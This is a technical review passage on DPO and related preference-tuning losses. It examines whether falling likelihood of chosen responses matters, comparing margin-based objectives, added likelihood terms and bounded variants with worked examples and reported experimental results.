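People who use a tuned model see the answers it samples, not the probabilities it assigns to responses in a preference dataset. On one view, developers should therefore judge the model by its answers, and worry about likelihood displacement only if the answers get worse. This view rests on a mathematical argument that the probability of chosen responses should fall, and on experiments in which keeping that probability high did not reliably improve the answers.

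### Why chosen responses should become less likely

Rafailov, Hejna and colleagues (2024), in *From r to Q*, average the log-ratio between the tuned model $\pi$ and the reference model over responses sampled from the reference model:

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = -\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi(\cdot|x)\big).$$

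This average is the KL divergence with the sign reversed. It is zero when training starts, because the two models are identical, and negative as soon as they differ. Any training that changes the model's distribution, whatever the loss, therefore lowers the average log-probability of the reference model's own responses.

Developers often fine-tune a model on the chosen responses before DPO and use the result as the reference model. If that model has learned the distribution of chosen responses well, those responses resemble its samples, so their average log-ratio should also be about minus the KL divergence.

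The earlier example with responses A and B shows why such a fall can be a good sign. Judges picked A in 90 percent of the pairs containing both, and A made up 70 percent of the chosen responses. A model fine-tuned on those responses gives A a probability of 0.70. DPO with $\beta=1$ then multiplies the odds of A by 9, which raises its probability to 0.95. But the average log-probability of the chosen responses falls by 0.35, because 30 percent of them are B, whose probability drops from 0.30 to 0.05. A chosen response is only the better of two, so a model that improves on the chosen responses has to give some of them less often.

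Rafailov and colleagues tested this with Pythia 2.8B on human comparisons of summaries. When they fine-tuned the model first, both chosen and rejected responses became less likely during DPO, although the margin grew. When they skipped that step, the average log-ratio showed little trend, and the chosen responses stayed more likely than at the start.

A more general identity, which follows from the same definition, explains the difference. If $p_+$ is the distribution of chosen responses,

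$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim p_+}\left[\log\frac{\pi(y|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y|x)}\right] = \mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})-\mathrm{KL}(p_+\,\|\,\pi).$$

Chosen responses become less likely on average only if the tuned model is further from their distribution than the reference model was. Fine-tuning the reference model on the chosen responses first brings its divergence from that distribution close to zero, which leaves almost no room for their likelihood to rise. Without that step, their likelihood can rise. For example, if the reference model gives A and B equal probability and $\beta=2$, the DPO optimum gives A a probability of 0.75, and the average log-probability of the chosen responses rises by 0.08.

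*A Probability–Quality Trade-off in Aligned Language Models* (2024) offers a related reason not to insist on likelihood. At the DPO optimum, $\log\pi^* = \log\pi_{\mathrm{ref}} + r/\beta - \log Z$, so among responses that are equally likely under the tuned model, those with higher rewards were less likely under the reference model. The paper reports this pattern in a 7-billion-parameter model tuned with DPO. However, the experiment measures quality by the ratio of the two models' probabilities, so it checks the theory but provides little evidence about what readers like.

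The expected-decline argument is correct, but it doesn't predict how far the probability of chosen responses will fall or which responses will gain. In the earlier example with three answers, the reference model's samples lose 0.45 on average at endpoint B, where the chosen answer gains, and 2.45 at endpoint A, where the model nearly always gives the answer that has no data. Both numbers agree with the equation. Rafailov and colleagues themselves warn that lowering the probability of all the data in favor of extrapolated responses could cause overfitting. *Rethinking DPO* (2025) raises the same objection and reports that probability did move to responses outside the training data. So a fall in the probability of chosen responses isn't in itself a malfunction, but the argument can't show that any particular fall is harmless.

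### Likelihood and win rates

Shi, Land and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding Likelihood Over-optimisation in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, tested whether models that keep the probability of chosen responses high give better answers. They trained the 7- and 35-billion-parameter versions of Cohere's Command R using DPO, IPO (described below) and a hinge loss. For each loss they tried six settings of its main hyperparameter. One dataset was UltraFeedback, with 62,600 training pairs, and the other was a private collection of more than 100,000.

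Shi and colleagues used a reward model to score the trained models' answers to 433 prompts and those of competitors such as GPT-3.5-Turbo and GPT-4o. They computed a win probability $\sigma(r_{\text{model}}-r_{\text{competitor}})$ from the two rewards and plotted it against the average log-probability per token of held-out chosen responses.

Models that assigned higher likelihood to chosen responses did not reliably produce better answers. A parabola fitted the relationship with about 24 percent less error than a straight line for the smaller model and 26 percent less for the larger one. A parabola always fits at least as well, because a straight line is a special case of it, but a reduction this large suggests real curvature. Larger gaps in likelihood between chosen and rejected responses didn't reliably improve answers either, and for DPO and IPO very large gaps coincided with falling win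 probability after about 1,000 steps. The best models usually had middling log-probabilities for both chosen and rejected responses.

Those comparisons are correlational, since changing a loss parameter changes much more than the likelihood of chosen responses. A more direct test added a likelihood term to DPO, with four weights at each of three values of $\beta$. The term barely changed the win probability when it barely changed the likelihood of chosen responses, and when it did raise that likelihood, it could still push the model past the point where win probability was highest.

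This supports the claim that maximizing chosen likelihood is the wrong goal, but not that likelihood can be ignored. Models with higher chosen likelihood recalled facts better on two sets of trivia and search questions, and the trend persisted when GPT-4o replaced a word-overlap score as the grader. A single win rate on mixed prompts can therefore miss a loss of quality on factual questions.

Shi and colleagues also found warning signs in the next-token distribution. With DPO and IPO, the entropy over the ten most likely next tokens first rose and then fell, and the turning point often coincided with the peak in win probability. With the hinge loss, that entropy kept rising while the ten tokens' combined probability shrank, which makes outputs more random. So even a developer who cares only about answers has reason to monitor the distribution.

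### Training against rejected responses

A stronger claim is that lowering the probability of rejected responses does useful work, especially on prompts unlike the training data. Wang, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Understanding Negative Learning in Large Language Model Fine-tuning*, separate the two parts of the DPO gradient, the push up on chosen responses and the push down on rejected ones. They take answers from the finished model and ask, at earlier checkpoints, whether each push was making those final answers more likely. The score is the inner product

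$$\delta = \nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}\cdot\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{part}},$$

where $\mathcal{L}_{\text{end}}$ is the negative log-likelihood of the final answers and $\mathcal{L}_{\text{part}}$ is one part of the DPO loss. A positive score means that a small step on that part moves the model toward its final answers.

Wang and colleagues trained Pythia 2.8B and Qwen3 1.7B on UltraFeedback. They report that, on held-out UltraFeedback prompts, the push up on chosen responses contributed most to moving the model toward its final answers. On prompts from a different helpfulness dataset, the push up contributed more early in training, but later the push down on rejected responses moved the model toward its final answers while the push up opposed that movement. They suggest that this late effect may help explain why DPO generalizes better than supervised fine-tuning, as earlier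 studies had reported.

The score can't show whether the final answers were good, so Wang and colleagues also removed parts of the loss. They removed the part that pushes down rejected responses during early training and, in a separate run, the part that pushes up chosen responses during late training, in each case when that part opposed the final answers. Both changes lowered win rates, so both parts helped even when they seemed to work against the outcome.

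They then built a variant of DPO that gradually shifts weight from the upward push to the downward push during training. It had higher win rates than standard DPO on both models and on Llama 3 8B, averaged over three runs. This is slightly hard to reconcile with the removal experiments, because at its extremes the schedule also drops the downward push early in training and the upward push late. The gradual transition and the doubled weight on the remaining part may account for the difference. The experiments are decent evidence that the downward push is useful, but its link to better generalization than supervised fine-tuning remains a hypothesis, because none of them compares the two methods' generalization while varying only the downward push.

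### Margins without a limit

Gheshlaghi Azar, Rowland and colleagues (2024) object in *A General Theoretical Paradigm to Understand Learning from Human Preferences* that DPO doesn't limit how large the margin can grow. If judges always prefer one response to another, the Bradley-Terry model can fit that preference only with an infinite reward gap. The optimum then gives the rejected response zero probability for every value of $\beta$, so the KL penalty no longer constrains that pair.

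Real preferences are rarely so certain, but they can look certain in small samples. If people prefer a response 80 percent of the time, three judges will all prefer it in 51 percent of cases, and a single judge can't show any disagreement. DPO then fits the preference as if it were certain.

Gheshlaghi Azar and colleagues argue that RLHF is less vulnerable in practice because developers regularize the reward network, which keeps its rewards finite. DPO has no separate reward network and so loses this protection. Their alternative, identity preference optimization (IPO), gives the margin $m$ a finite target:

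$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{IPO}}=\mathbb{E}\left[\left(m-\frac{1}{2\beta}\right)^2\right].$$

When two responses start equally likely and a judge always prefers the first, IPO gives the first a probability of $\sigma(1/2\beta)$, which is 0.62 for $\beta=1$ and 0.993 for $\beta=0.1$. The DPO optimum is 1 in both cases. In a small simulation with three responses and one consistent verdict per pair, DPO converged to always giving the top response at every $\beta$ tested, while IPO stayed closer to the reference model when $\beta$ was larger.

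IPO corrects the margin view more than it rejects it, because its loss still depends only on the margin. Endpoints A and B of the three-answer example have the same margin, 2.30, so they have the same IPO loss. With one verdict per pair, IPO also sets the same target for a near-tie as for a clear win. Lan (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning for Scalable and Trustworthy Intelligent Systems*, gives an example of a near-tie between two good responses with rewards of 0.95 and 0.91. Lan argues that DPO tends to make both less likely to separate them, and proposes weighting the rejected response by prior knowledge of its reward.

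### How far a model can move before its answers get worse

In *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization in Direct Alignment Algorithms*, Rafailov, Chittepu and colleagues (2024) tested how answers change as a model moves away from its reference. They trained Pythia models with 1, 2.8 and 6.9 billion parameters to summarize Reddit posts, using DPO, IPO and SLiC (a hinge loss). They tried seven values of $\beta$ for each combination of model size and loss. GPT-4 judged the models' summaries against human-written ones.

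Win rates rose at first and then fell as the KL divergence from the reference model grew. With loose KL constraints, models often peaked after only a quarter of the data. A formula from earlier work on reinforcement learning fitted the curves well:

$$R(d)=d\,(a-b\log d),\qquad d=\sqrt{\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})}.$$

Here $R$ is the win rate, and $a$ and $b$ are fitted constants. The derivative, $a-b\log d-b$, is zero at $d=e^{a/b-1}$, where the win rate peaks. Moving past that point makes the summaries worse. The formula had half the error of a quadratic in the KL divergence, but a quadratic in $d$ did about as well, so the evidence for a rise and then a fall is stronger than the evidence for this exact formula.

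The 1-billion-parameter model moved furthest from the reference model and deteriorated almost immediately. IPO generally moved less than DPO or SLiC at the same $\beta$, and with the largest model it showed little or no decline. This fits the argument for a finite target margin. A penalty on response length changed the curves but did not eliminate the deterioration.

Rafailov and colleagues then plotted win rates against the square root of the average fall in the log-probability of held-out chosen responses, and the hump appeared again. They conclude that falling likelihood need not hurt performance and is even necessary for improvement, up to a point. "Necessary" is a little strong as a causal claim. By the expected-decline argument, this fall roughly measures how far the model has moved, so the plot largely shows the same movement in a different way.

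Stronger evidence against this view is that, for DPO and SLiC, how accurately a model's margins ranked the preference pairs had almost no correlation with its win rate. IPO showed a weak correlation, but only because larger models did better on both measures. The preference loss predicted win rate similarly poorly. Developers who want to judge a model by its answers have to sample and evaluate those answers, since they can't use the training statistics to decide when to stop training.

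### When the model cannot express the true rewards

The objections so far involve limited data or too much training. In the three-response counterexample from *Why DPO is a Misspecified Estimator and How to Fix It*, DPO fails instead because the model can't express the true rewards. Every setting of a model's parameters implies a reward function, $\beta\log(\pi_\theta/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})$. DPO picks the one whose preference probabilities best match the true ones, measured by a KL divergence that weights each pair by how often it occurs in the data. Those weights don't matter if the model can express the true rewards, but otherwise they determine which errors it makes.

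In the counterexample, the three responses have true rewards 2, 3 and 1, so response 2 is best. The model has a single parameter $\theta$ and gives the responses probabilities proportional to $e^{\theta}$, $e^{-\theta}$ and $1$, so raising the probability of response 1 always lowers that of response 2. The model starts at $\theta=0$, where all three responses are equally likely.

Suppose nearly all comparisons are between responses 1 and 3. The true reward gap is 1 and the model's implied gap is $\beta\theta$, so DPO sets $\theta=1/\beta$. This correctly makes response 1 more likely than response 3, but it also makes response 2, the best response, the least likely. If nearly all comparisons are instead between responses 1 and 2, the true gap is −1 and the implied gap is $2\beta\theta$, so DPO moves $\theta$ in the right direction, to $-1/(2\beta)$. The table gives the results for $\beta=1$.

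| Training | Response 1 | Response 2 (best) | Response 3 | Average reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (reference model) | 0.33 | 0.33 | 0.33 | 2.00 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 3 | 0.67 | 0.09 | 0.24 | 1.85 |
| DPO, mostly 1 against 2 | 0.19 | 0.51 | 0.31 | 2.20 |
| RLHF with the true rewards | 0.09 | 0.66 | 0.25 | 2.42 |

DPO on the wrong mix of pairs leaves the model worse than it was before tuning. RLHF with accurate rewards can't do this if it finds the optimum, because it could always keep the reference model and incur no penalty. The DPO failure also goes beyond likelihood displacement, because the model ranks response 1 above response 2 even though the judges prefer response 2.

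The proposed repair, AuxDPO, adds an adjustable number $\delta$ to the implied reward of each response during training. These numbers can absorb the part of the true reward that the model can't express. To stop them from absorbing everything, a penalty pushes them toward values that satisfy

$$\mathbb{E}_{y\sim\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}}\big[\delta(y)\,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y)\big]=0,$$

with the gradient taken at the reference model. Adding such a $\delta$ to the reward would not, to a first approximation, change where RLHF moves the model.

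In the example, this condition forces responses 1 and 2 to have the same $\delta$. With $\theta=-0.5$ and $\beta=1$, setting $\delta$ to 1.5 for both and 0 for response 3 reproduces all three reward gaps exactly. The solution no longer depends on which pairs are common. This solution matches the third row of the table, so it moves in the right direction but only about half as far as RLHF. The guarantee of a match holds for large $\beta$, where tuning makes only small changes.

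In the paper's experiments, Llama 3.1 8B scored 25.4 percent on MMLU-Pro, a hard multiple-choice test, before tuning. Training on UltraFeedback raised this to 27.1 percent with DPO, 31.7 with IPO and 39.3 with AuxDPO. Despite its small overall gain, DPO lowered scores in some subjects. In history, the score fell from 38.1 to 32.6 percent with DPO but rose to 47.4 with AuxDPO. These large differences don't establish that misspecification was the cause. UltraFeedback is a general preference dataset, so much of the gain may come from the model getting better at using or presenting knowledge it already had.

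Language models have billions of parameters, whereas the model in the counterexample has one, and they may come much closer to expressing the true rewards. Still, the counterexample shows that the classic advantage of discriminative training when the model is misspecified need not carry over to DPO, whose training criterion differs from the average reward.

Supporters of the margin view need to show that answers can stay good when the model's output distribution changes a lot. High win rates on prompts similar to the training data are not enough. The answers would also have to remain factually accurate and stay good on unfamiliar prompts and across repeated samples, since a model that has lost most of its alternative answers can still score well with one polished answer per prompt.

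## The view that a likelihood term must be added

Another response to likelihood displacement is to change the loss so that it constrains the probability of good responses. The usual reason, given in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026), is that DPO can teach a model to score correct reasoning above incorrect reasoning without teaching it to produce correct reasoning. The usual remedy is to add a likelihood term, the negative log-likelihood (NLL) of the chosen responses, which turns the preference loss into a blended objective much like the multi-conditional ones for classifiers.

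### The blended losses

The best-known result comes from school mathematics. Pang, Yuan and colleagues (2024), in *Iterative Reasoning Preference Optimization*, had Llama 2 70B write 30 solutions to each training problem and paired solutions that reached the right answer with ones that did not. They then trained the model with

$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}} - \frac{\alpha}{|y_w|}\log\pi_\theta(y_w|x),$$

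where $|y_w|$ is the number of tokens in the chosen solution. Fine-tuning on the chosen solutions alone raised test accuracy from 55.6 to 65.2 percent, and DPO alone raised it to 61.8. The blend with $\alpha=1$ reached 73.1 percent, and three more rounds with fresh solutions took it to 81.6. Under DPO the chosen solutions became less likely, while under the blend they became more likely. Fine-tuning alone made the rejected solutions more likely too, by almost as much as the chosen ones.

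Fine-tuning first and then running DPO reached only 60.3 percent, so the likelihood term has to be active during preference training. The *Guide* suggests that DPO fails on reasoning because the chosen response may be very unlike what the model would write. That can't be the main reason here, since the model generated most of the chosen solutions itself.

Other blends from the same period differ in their preference loss and in what the likelihood term fits. *SLiC-HF* (Zhao, Joshi and colleagues, 2023) uses a hinge loss, which is zero once the chosen response is more likely than the rejected one by a set amount $\delta$. While the loss is zero, only the likelihood term trains the model on that pair. *Contrastive Preference Optimization* (CPO, 2024) and *ORPO* (2024) both drop the reference model. *ORPO* also gives the likelihood term full weight and puts the adjustable weight on the preference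 loss. In the table, $\pi_w$ and $\pi_l$ are the model's probabilities for the chosen and rejected responses, $m$ is the margin relative to the reference model, and $o=\pi/(1-\pi)$ is the odds.

| Method | Preference loss | Likelihood term |
|---|---|---|
| SLiC-HF | $\max(0,\ \delta-\log\pi_w+\log\pi_l)$ | $-\lambda\log\pi(y_{\mathrm{target}})$ |
| CPO | $-\log\sigma(\beta\log\pi_w-\beta\log\pi_l)$ | $-\log\pi_w$ |
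| ORPO | $-\lambda\log\sigma(\log o_w-\log o_l)$ | $-\log\pi_w$ |
| DPO plus NLL | $-\log\sigma(\beta m)$ | $-\frac{\alpha}{\lvert y_w\rvert}\log\pi_w$ |

Zhao and colleagues trained a model with 770 million parameters to summarize Reddit posts. They tried two targets for the likelihood term: human-written summaries and the model's own best samples. With either target, a ranking model scored the tuned model's summaries above human ones 86 percent of the time. The figure was 45 percent before this training and 65 percent after ordinary fine-tuning on the best samples, so the preference loss accounted for much of the gain. The same ranking model had selected the training pairs, but human raters also picked the tuned model's summary as the best of four in 73 of 100 cases.

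CPO was designed for translation. *InPars+* (2025) describes CPO's likelihood term as behavior cloning, which keeps the model's output close to that of the teacher it learns from. The term does not keep the output close to human translations. In German, the larger CPO model's BLEU score, which measures word overlap with a human translation, fell from 31.5 to 27.7, while four learned measures of quality rose, one of them from 96.5 to 97.5. According to *InPars+*, CPO picks the preferred translations with an automatic metric that ignores the human translation, so training partly rewarded the kind of score that then improved.

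DPO-Positive (2024) is a more limited intervention. In the notation of *Rethinking DPO*, with $r_w$ and $r_l$ for $\beta$ times each response's log-ratio to the reference model, its loss is

$$-\log\sigma\big(r_w-r_l-\lambda\max(0,-r_w)\big).$$

The penalty applies only when the chosen response becomes less likely than it was under the reference model, so it does not reward raising the likelihood above that level.

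Large developers also adopted likelihood terms. NVIDIA's *Nemotron-4 340B Technical Report* (2024) reports that the likelihoods of both chosen and rejected responses fell steadily under DPO, even when the chosen responses were good, and that gains on one benchmark usually came with losses on another. NVIDIA added an NLL term with a weight between 0.00001 and 0.001. Over this stage, the score on a knowledge test went from 78.3 to 78.4 percent, and the score on a chat benchmark fell from 7.99 to 7.90. These scores fit the claim that the term protects knowledge, but the stage-by-stage results include no run without it.

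Researchers still add the likelihood term. *AIPO* (2024) and *CRPO* (2025) do so following Meta's report on Llama 3. *Mitigating Social Sycophancy via Pluralistic Preference Optimization* (October 2026) trains with the loss of Pang and colleagues and reports that it outperforms plain DPO in that setting. The *Guide* shows the combined loss as a setting in TRL, an open-source training library, with a weight of 1 on each part.

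### Breaking the tie

In the example with three answers, endpoints A and B had the same DPO loss, 0.095, although the chosen answer had a probability of 0.04 at A and 0.70 at B. An NLL term with a weight of 0.1 adds 0.322 at A and 0.036 at B, which makes the total loss much lower at B (0.131) than at A (0.417).

DPO-Positive also favors B, because the chosen answer started at 0.40 and A gives it far less. But it assigns the same loss to B and to a model that gives the chosen answer 0.40, the rejected one 0.04 and the third answer 0.56, because in both the ratio is ten to one and the chosen answer has not fallen. *Rethinking DPO* reports such a case in a small experiment with four prompts and four responses to each. On one prompt, DPO-Positive left the chosen response almost exactly where it started and moved probability to a response outside the data.

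But B does not minimize the blended loss. If the chosen answer wins every comparison, the loss keeps falling until that answer has a probability of 1 and the others have 0, for any positive weight. If judges sometimes pick the other answer, the two compared answers share the probability, but the third still ends with none. The likelihood term pushes down the probability of any answer that never appears among the chosen responses. Real training stops long before this limit, and shared parameters shift some probability to similar responses, but the term still pushes in the same direction.

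### The likelihood term as a guard against wrong rewards

Liu, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *Provably Mitigating Overoptimization in RLHF*, give the most developed theoretical case for the term. They start from the premise that preference data provide little information about the reward of responses unlike those in the data. A fitted reward function may therefore give such responses high rewards by accident, and a model tuned to maximize reward will learn to produce them.

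Their safeguard is to choose the model that does best under an adversarially chosen reward function:

$$\max_{\pi}\min_{r}\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}\big[r(x,y)-r(x,y')-\beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)\Big\}.$$

Here $y$ comes from the model $\pi$ and $y'$ from a fixed baseline distribution $\pi_{\mathrm{base}}$. The last term is the Bradley-Terry loss of $r$ on the recorded comparisons. This loss penalizes an adversary for contradicting the comparisons, but the adversary can lower the reward of any response that the data don't constrain with little penalty. The baseline is included because comparisons determine only differences between rewards.

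This problem looks intractable, but it simplifies in three steps. First, under conditions discussed below, one can swap the maximum and the minimum. For each reward function, the best model is then the familiar solution of the KL-regularized problem, $\pi_r\propto\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}\exp(r/\beta)$, and the maximum equals $\beta\log Z_r(x)$. What remains is

$$\min_r\Big\{\eta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\beta\log Z_r(x)-r(x,y')\big]+\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{pref}}(r)\Big\}.$$

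Finally, one writes the reward in terms of the model, as in the derivation of DPO: $r=\beta\log(\pi_r/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}})+\beta\log Z_r$. The two $Z_r$ terms cancel and the preference loss becomes the DPO loss. Dropping a constant that depends only on the reference model gives

$$\min_\theta\;\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DPO}}(\theta)-\eta\beta\,\mathbb{E}_{y'\sim\pi_{\mathrm{base}}}\big[\log\pi_\theta(y'|x)\big].$$

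If the baseline is the distribution of chosen responses, this is exactly DPO plus an NLL term. Liu and colleagues point out that changing $\beta$ in DPO rescales each pair's gradient, while the likelihood term changes its direction.

They prove that the resulting model's average true reward falls short of that of any competing model by at most a constant divided by $\sqrt N$, where $N$ is the number of comparisons. The proof needs several assumptions:

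- The true reward function belongs to the class that the method searches, and its values lie between 0 and some number $R$.
- The comparisons cover the responses of the competing model and the baseline well enough to estimate the difference between their rewards.
- The class of reward functions is compact, and the objective behaves like a convex function on it. This holds, for example, for suitably bounded rewards that are linear in their parameters.
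- Training finds the exact minimum.

Language models satisfy these assumptions only loosely. The rewards that a neural network of fixed size can express do not generally form a convex set, and the earlier one-parameter counterexample showed how DPO fails when the true reward lies outside the class.

The constant in the bound is also very large, because it contains the factor $(1+e^R)^2$. Suppose rewards range from 0 to 5, so that the best response beats the worst 99.3 percent of the time. No model can then fall short by more than 5, so the bound is uninformative until there are about 30 million comparisons, even with the coverage coefficient and the complexity of the reward class set to 1 and the remaining term ignored. If rewards range from 0 to 3, the threshold is about 33,000 comparisons. A reward class with billions of parameters would raise both numbers far higher.

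So the theorem supports the form of the objective much more than it supports any guarantee for a real model. It also usefully predicts that the likelihood term's weight relative to DPO should halve when the number of comparisons quadruples, because the proof sets $\eta$ proportional to $1/\sqrt N$. This agrees with the classic hybrids, in which a generative term's benefit as a regularizer shrinks as labeled data grow. The theorem's guarantee covers only average reward, not calibration or diversity.

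### How much the term helps

Pang and colleagues found a gain of 11 points, but the gains in later comparisons were much smaller. The table gives scores for DPO with and without an NLL term, and both models in each row were trained on the same preference data.

| Test | Model | DPO | DPO plus NLL |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Llama 2 70B | 61.8 | 73.1 |
| School mathematics (GSM8K) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 27.5 | 26.9 |
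| Following instructions (IFEval) | Qwen2.5 0.5B | 25.3 | 26.0 |
| Following instructions (IFEval) | Qwen2.5 7B | 72.7 | 73.5 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled) | Mistral 7B | 21.2 | 23.3 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled) | Gemma 7B | 15.4 | 15.5 |
| Chat (AlpacaEval 2.0, length-controlled) | Llama 3 8B | 24.3 | 26.1 |

The Qwen results come from *Rethinking DPO*, which ran each configuration once. IFEval has 541 prompts, so differences of less than a point could easily be noise. The Mistral and Gemma results come from Liu and colleagues, who also had GPT-4 compare answers to 150 prompts for each model. GPT-4 picked the blend over DPO 56 and 54 percent of the time, but with so few prompts, neither result is clearly different from an even split. The blend had a much clearer effect on likelihood, keeping the chosen responses notably more likely than DPO did in both models.

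The Llama 3 result comes from *Mitigating Mismatch within Reference-Based Preference Optimization* (Yuan, Yu and colleagues, 2026). They tried weights of 0.01, 0.03, 0.1, 0.3 and 0.5, and 0.03 did best. The gain in the table is probably a little too high, because they chose the weight by its score on the same benchmark. When they left out the correction for answer length, the win rate was 21.9 percent whether or not they added the term. The share of held-out pairs in which the model made the chosen response more likely than the rejected one rose only from 55.9 to 56.3 percent.

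Their own method, HyPO, raised that share to 60.4 percent without any likelihood term. It changes DPO only on pairs where the reference model prefers the rejected response, because DPO's loss on these pairs can be low even when the model being trained still ranks them wrongly. HyPO treats the reference model as neutral on these pairs, so training keeps pushing the model until it ranks them correctly itself. HyPO's length-controlled win rate was 28.8 percent, against 26.1 for DPO with the likelihood term. A better margin may therefore provide much of the benefit people hope to get from the term.

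*AIPO* also casts doubt on this view, because one of its intermediate losses improved performance while lowering the probability of both the chosen and rejected responses. *AIPO* still adds an NLL term, on the grounds that rapid changes in the output distribution may be unstable.

Model size and training data may both help explain why the first mathematics experiment showed such a large gain. Pang and colleagues trained on correct solutions that the model had mostly written itself, so raising their probability required little change in style and reinforced something the model could already do. The Qwen experiment instead used a ready-made dataset, UltraInteract. The Qwen model was also fine-tuned on the chosen responses first, but this probably doesn't explain the difference, because the blend of Pang and colleagues reached the same 73.1 percent with and without that step.

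Chat benchmarks may also miss the benefit of adding a likelihood term. In the refusal experiment by Razin and colleagues, the term prevented a large fall in refusals of unsafe requests, which a small difference in win rate would not reveal.

### What a weight means

The reported weights range from 0.00001 to 1, but they are not on the same scale because some losses sum log-probabilities over the whole response and others average them over tokens. The comparison also depends on $\beta$, because DPO pushes up the chosen response's log-probability with a weight of $\beta\sigma(-\beta m)$, which is $\beta/2$ when training starts.

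*Rethinking DPO* argues that with the common settings $\beta=0.1$ and $\alpha=1$, the NLL term outweighs DPO's push on the chosen response by at least a factor of ten. This is correct if the NLL term is summed over the response's tokens, but Pang and colleagues, who used these settings, averaged it. For a 200-token solution, their NLL term has a weight of 0.005 on the total log-probability, a tenth of DPO's weight of 0.05 at the start of training.

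The weight of 0.03 in the sweep by Yuan, Yu and colleagues must also apply to a per-token average. They report that at a weight of 0.5 the likelihood term roughly equaled the DPO loss at the start of training, which is 0.69. The unweighted NLL was therefore about 1.4, which is plausible for one token but far too small for a whole response. The next table converts three settings to a common scale, assuming 200-token responses and, for Liu and colleagues, an implementation that follows their formula.

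| Source | Reported weight | $\beta$ | Increase in the push on the chosen response at the start |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pang and colleagues | 1, per-token average | 0.1 | 10% |
| Yuan, Yu and colleagues | 0.03, per-token average | 0.01 | 3% |
| Liu and colleagues | 0.005 times $\beta$, whole response | any | 1% |

All three are small corrections at first, but a constant likelihood term matters more as the margin grows. In the setting of Pang and colleagues, it pushes on the chosen response as strongly as DPO does once the margin reaches about 30.

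*Rethinking DPO* reports an extreme case, in which Qwen2.5 0.5B was trained for 100 epochs on 1 percent of UltraFeedback. DPO plus NLL with $\alpha=1$ drove the probability of the chosen responses toward 100 percent and moved the model far from the reference model. Training for so long on so few examples invites memorization, so the result is more a warning about long training than a forecast for a normal run of one epoch. The paper also plots the blended loss for a single pair at four weights. At 0.01 and 0.1 the loss had much the same shape as DPO's, at 1 it favored raising the probability of the chosen response, and at 10 it pulled the model far from the reference. Those weights apply to one probability per response, so they can't be used for a loss averaged over tokens.

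### Limiting the push on the rejected response

Instead of pushing harder on the chosen response, one can limit what the model gains from making the rejected one less likely. The bounded loss in *Rethinking DPO* replaces the model's probability for the rejected response with a mixture:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l|x)}-\beta\log\frac{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right),\qquad \pi_{\mathrm{mix}}=\lambda\pi_\theta+(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}.$$

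With $\lambda=0.5$, the mixture cannot fall below half of the reference model's probability. Driving the rejected response's probability to zero therefore adds at most $\log 2$, or 0.69, to the margin, and any further improvement has to come from the chosen response. In the example with three answers and $\beta=1$, this loss is 1.80 at endpoint A and 0.29 at B, so it breaks the tie without a likelihood term.

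It also sets a floor on the probability of the chosen response. If the loss on a pair never rises above its starting value, then $\pi_\theta(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l)$ is at least $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w)/\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$. Since $\pi_{\mathrm{mix}}(y_l)$ is at least $(1-\lambda)\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l)$, the chosen response keeps at least a share $1-\lambda$ of its original probability. This limit is very strict for a long response, but the proof covers only a dataset with a single pair. With many pairs, the average loss can fall while the loss on some of them rises.

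In the long training run on 1 percent of UltraFeedback, the bounded loss raised the likelihood of the chosen responses and kept the model close to the reference model. It also scored highest in the paper's main comparisons, with 27.2 and 74.3 on IFEval for the two Qwen models and 30.0 on GSM8K, though its lead over other methods was mostly small. A model that always gives the chosen response still minimizes the loss for a single pair, so the loss controls the course of training better than the final result.

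Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2025), in *DPO-Shift*, use an even simpler change. They multiply the rejected response's log-ratio by a number $f$ slightly below 1:

$$-\log\sigma\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_w|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_w|x)}-f\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y_l|x)}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y_l|x)}\right).$$

The push on the chosen response is then $1/f$ times the push on the rejected one. By the earlier formulas for one training step, this helps the chosen response when $s_w\cdot s_l$ is positive and slows the margin's growth when $s_w\cdot s_l$ is less than $\|s_l\|^2$. Yang and colleagues proved a version of this and found that the first condition held for 71 percent of UltraFeedback pairs and the second for 82 percent.

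In experiments with Llama 3 8B and Qwen2 7B, chosen responses became more likely as $f$ fell from 0.95 to 0.5, but the models' margins ranked fewer held-out pairs correctly. With $f=1.05$, Llama 3 quickly began to produce unreadable text.

Perplexity on held-out chosen responses was 19.0 after DPO but only 4.5 with $f=0.95$. A 5 percent change in the balance between the two pushes therefore prevented a loss of about 1.4 in log-probability per token. This is plausible if the two gradients nearly cancel, because a small imbalance then determines the direction of drift and adds up over thousands of steps. The same near-cancellation may explain why the small likelihood weights in the table above can have a large effect on likelihood.

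But the answers scored about the same on MT-Bench, a chat benchmark with scores from 1 to 10. With $f=0.95$, Llama 3 scored 6.44, against 6.51 with DPO, and Qwen2 scored 6.88 with both. Of the 16 settings of $f$, including some that varied it during training, seven beat DPO on Llama 3 and three did on Qwen2. Yang and colleagues report better win rates in a separate test, but the judge in that test saw the dataset's reference answer and rewarded closeness to it, which favors a method that keeps chosen responses likely.

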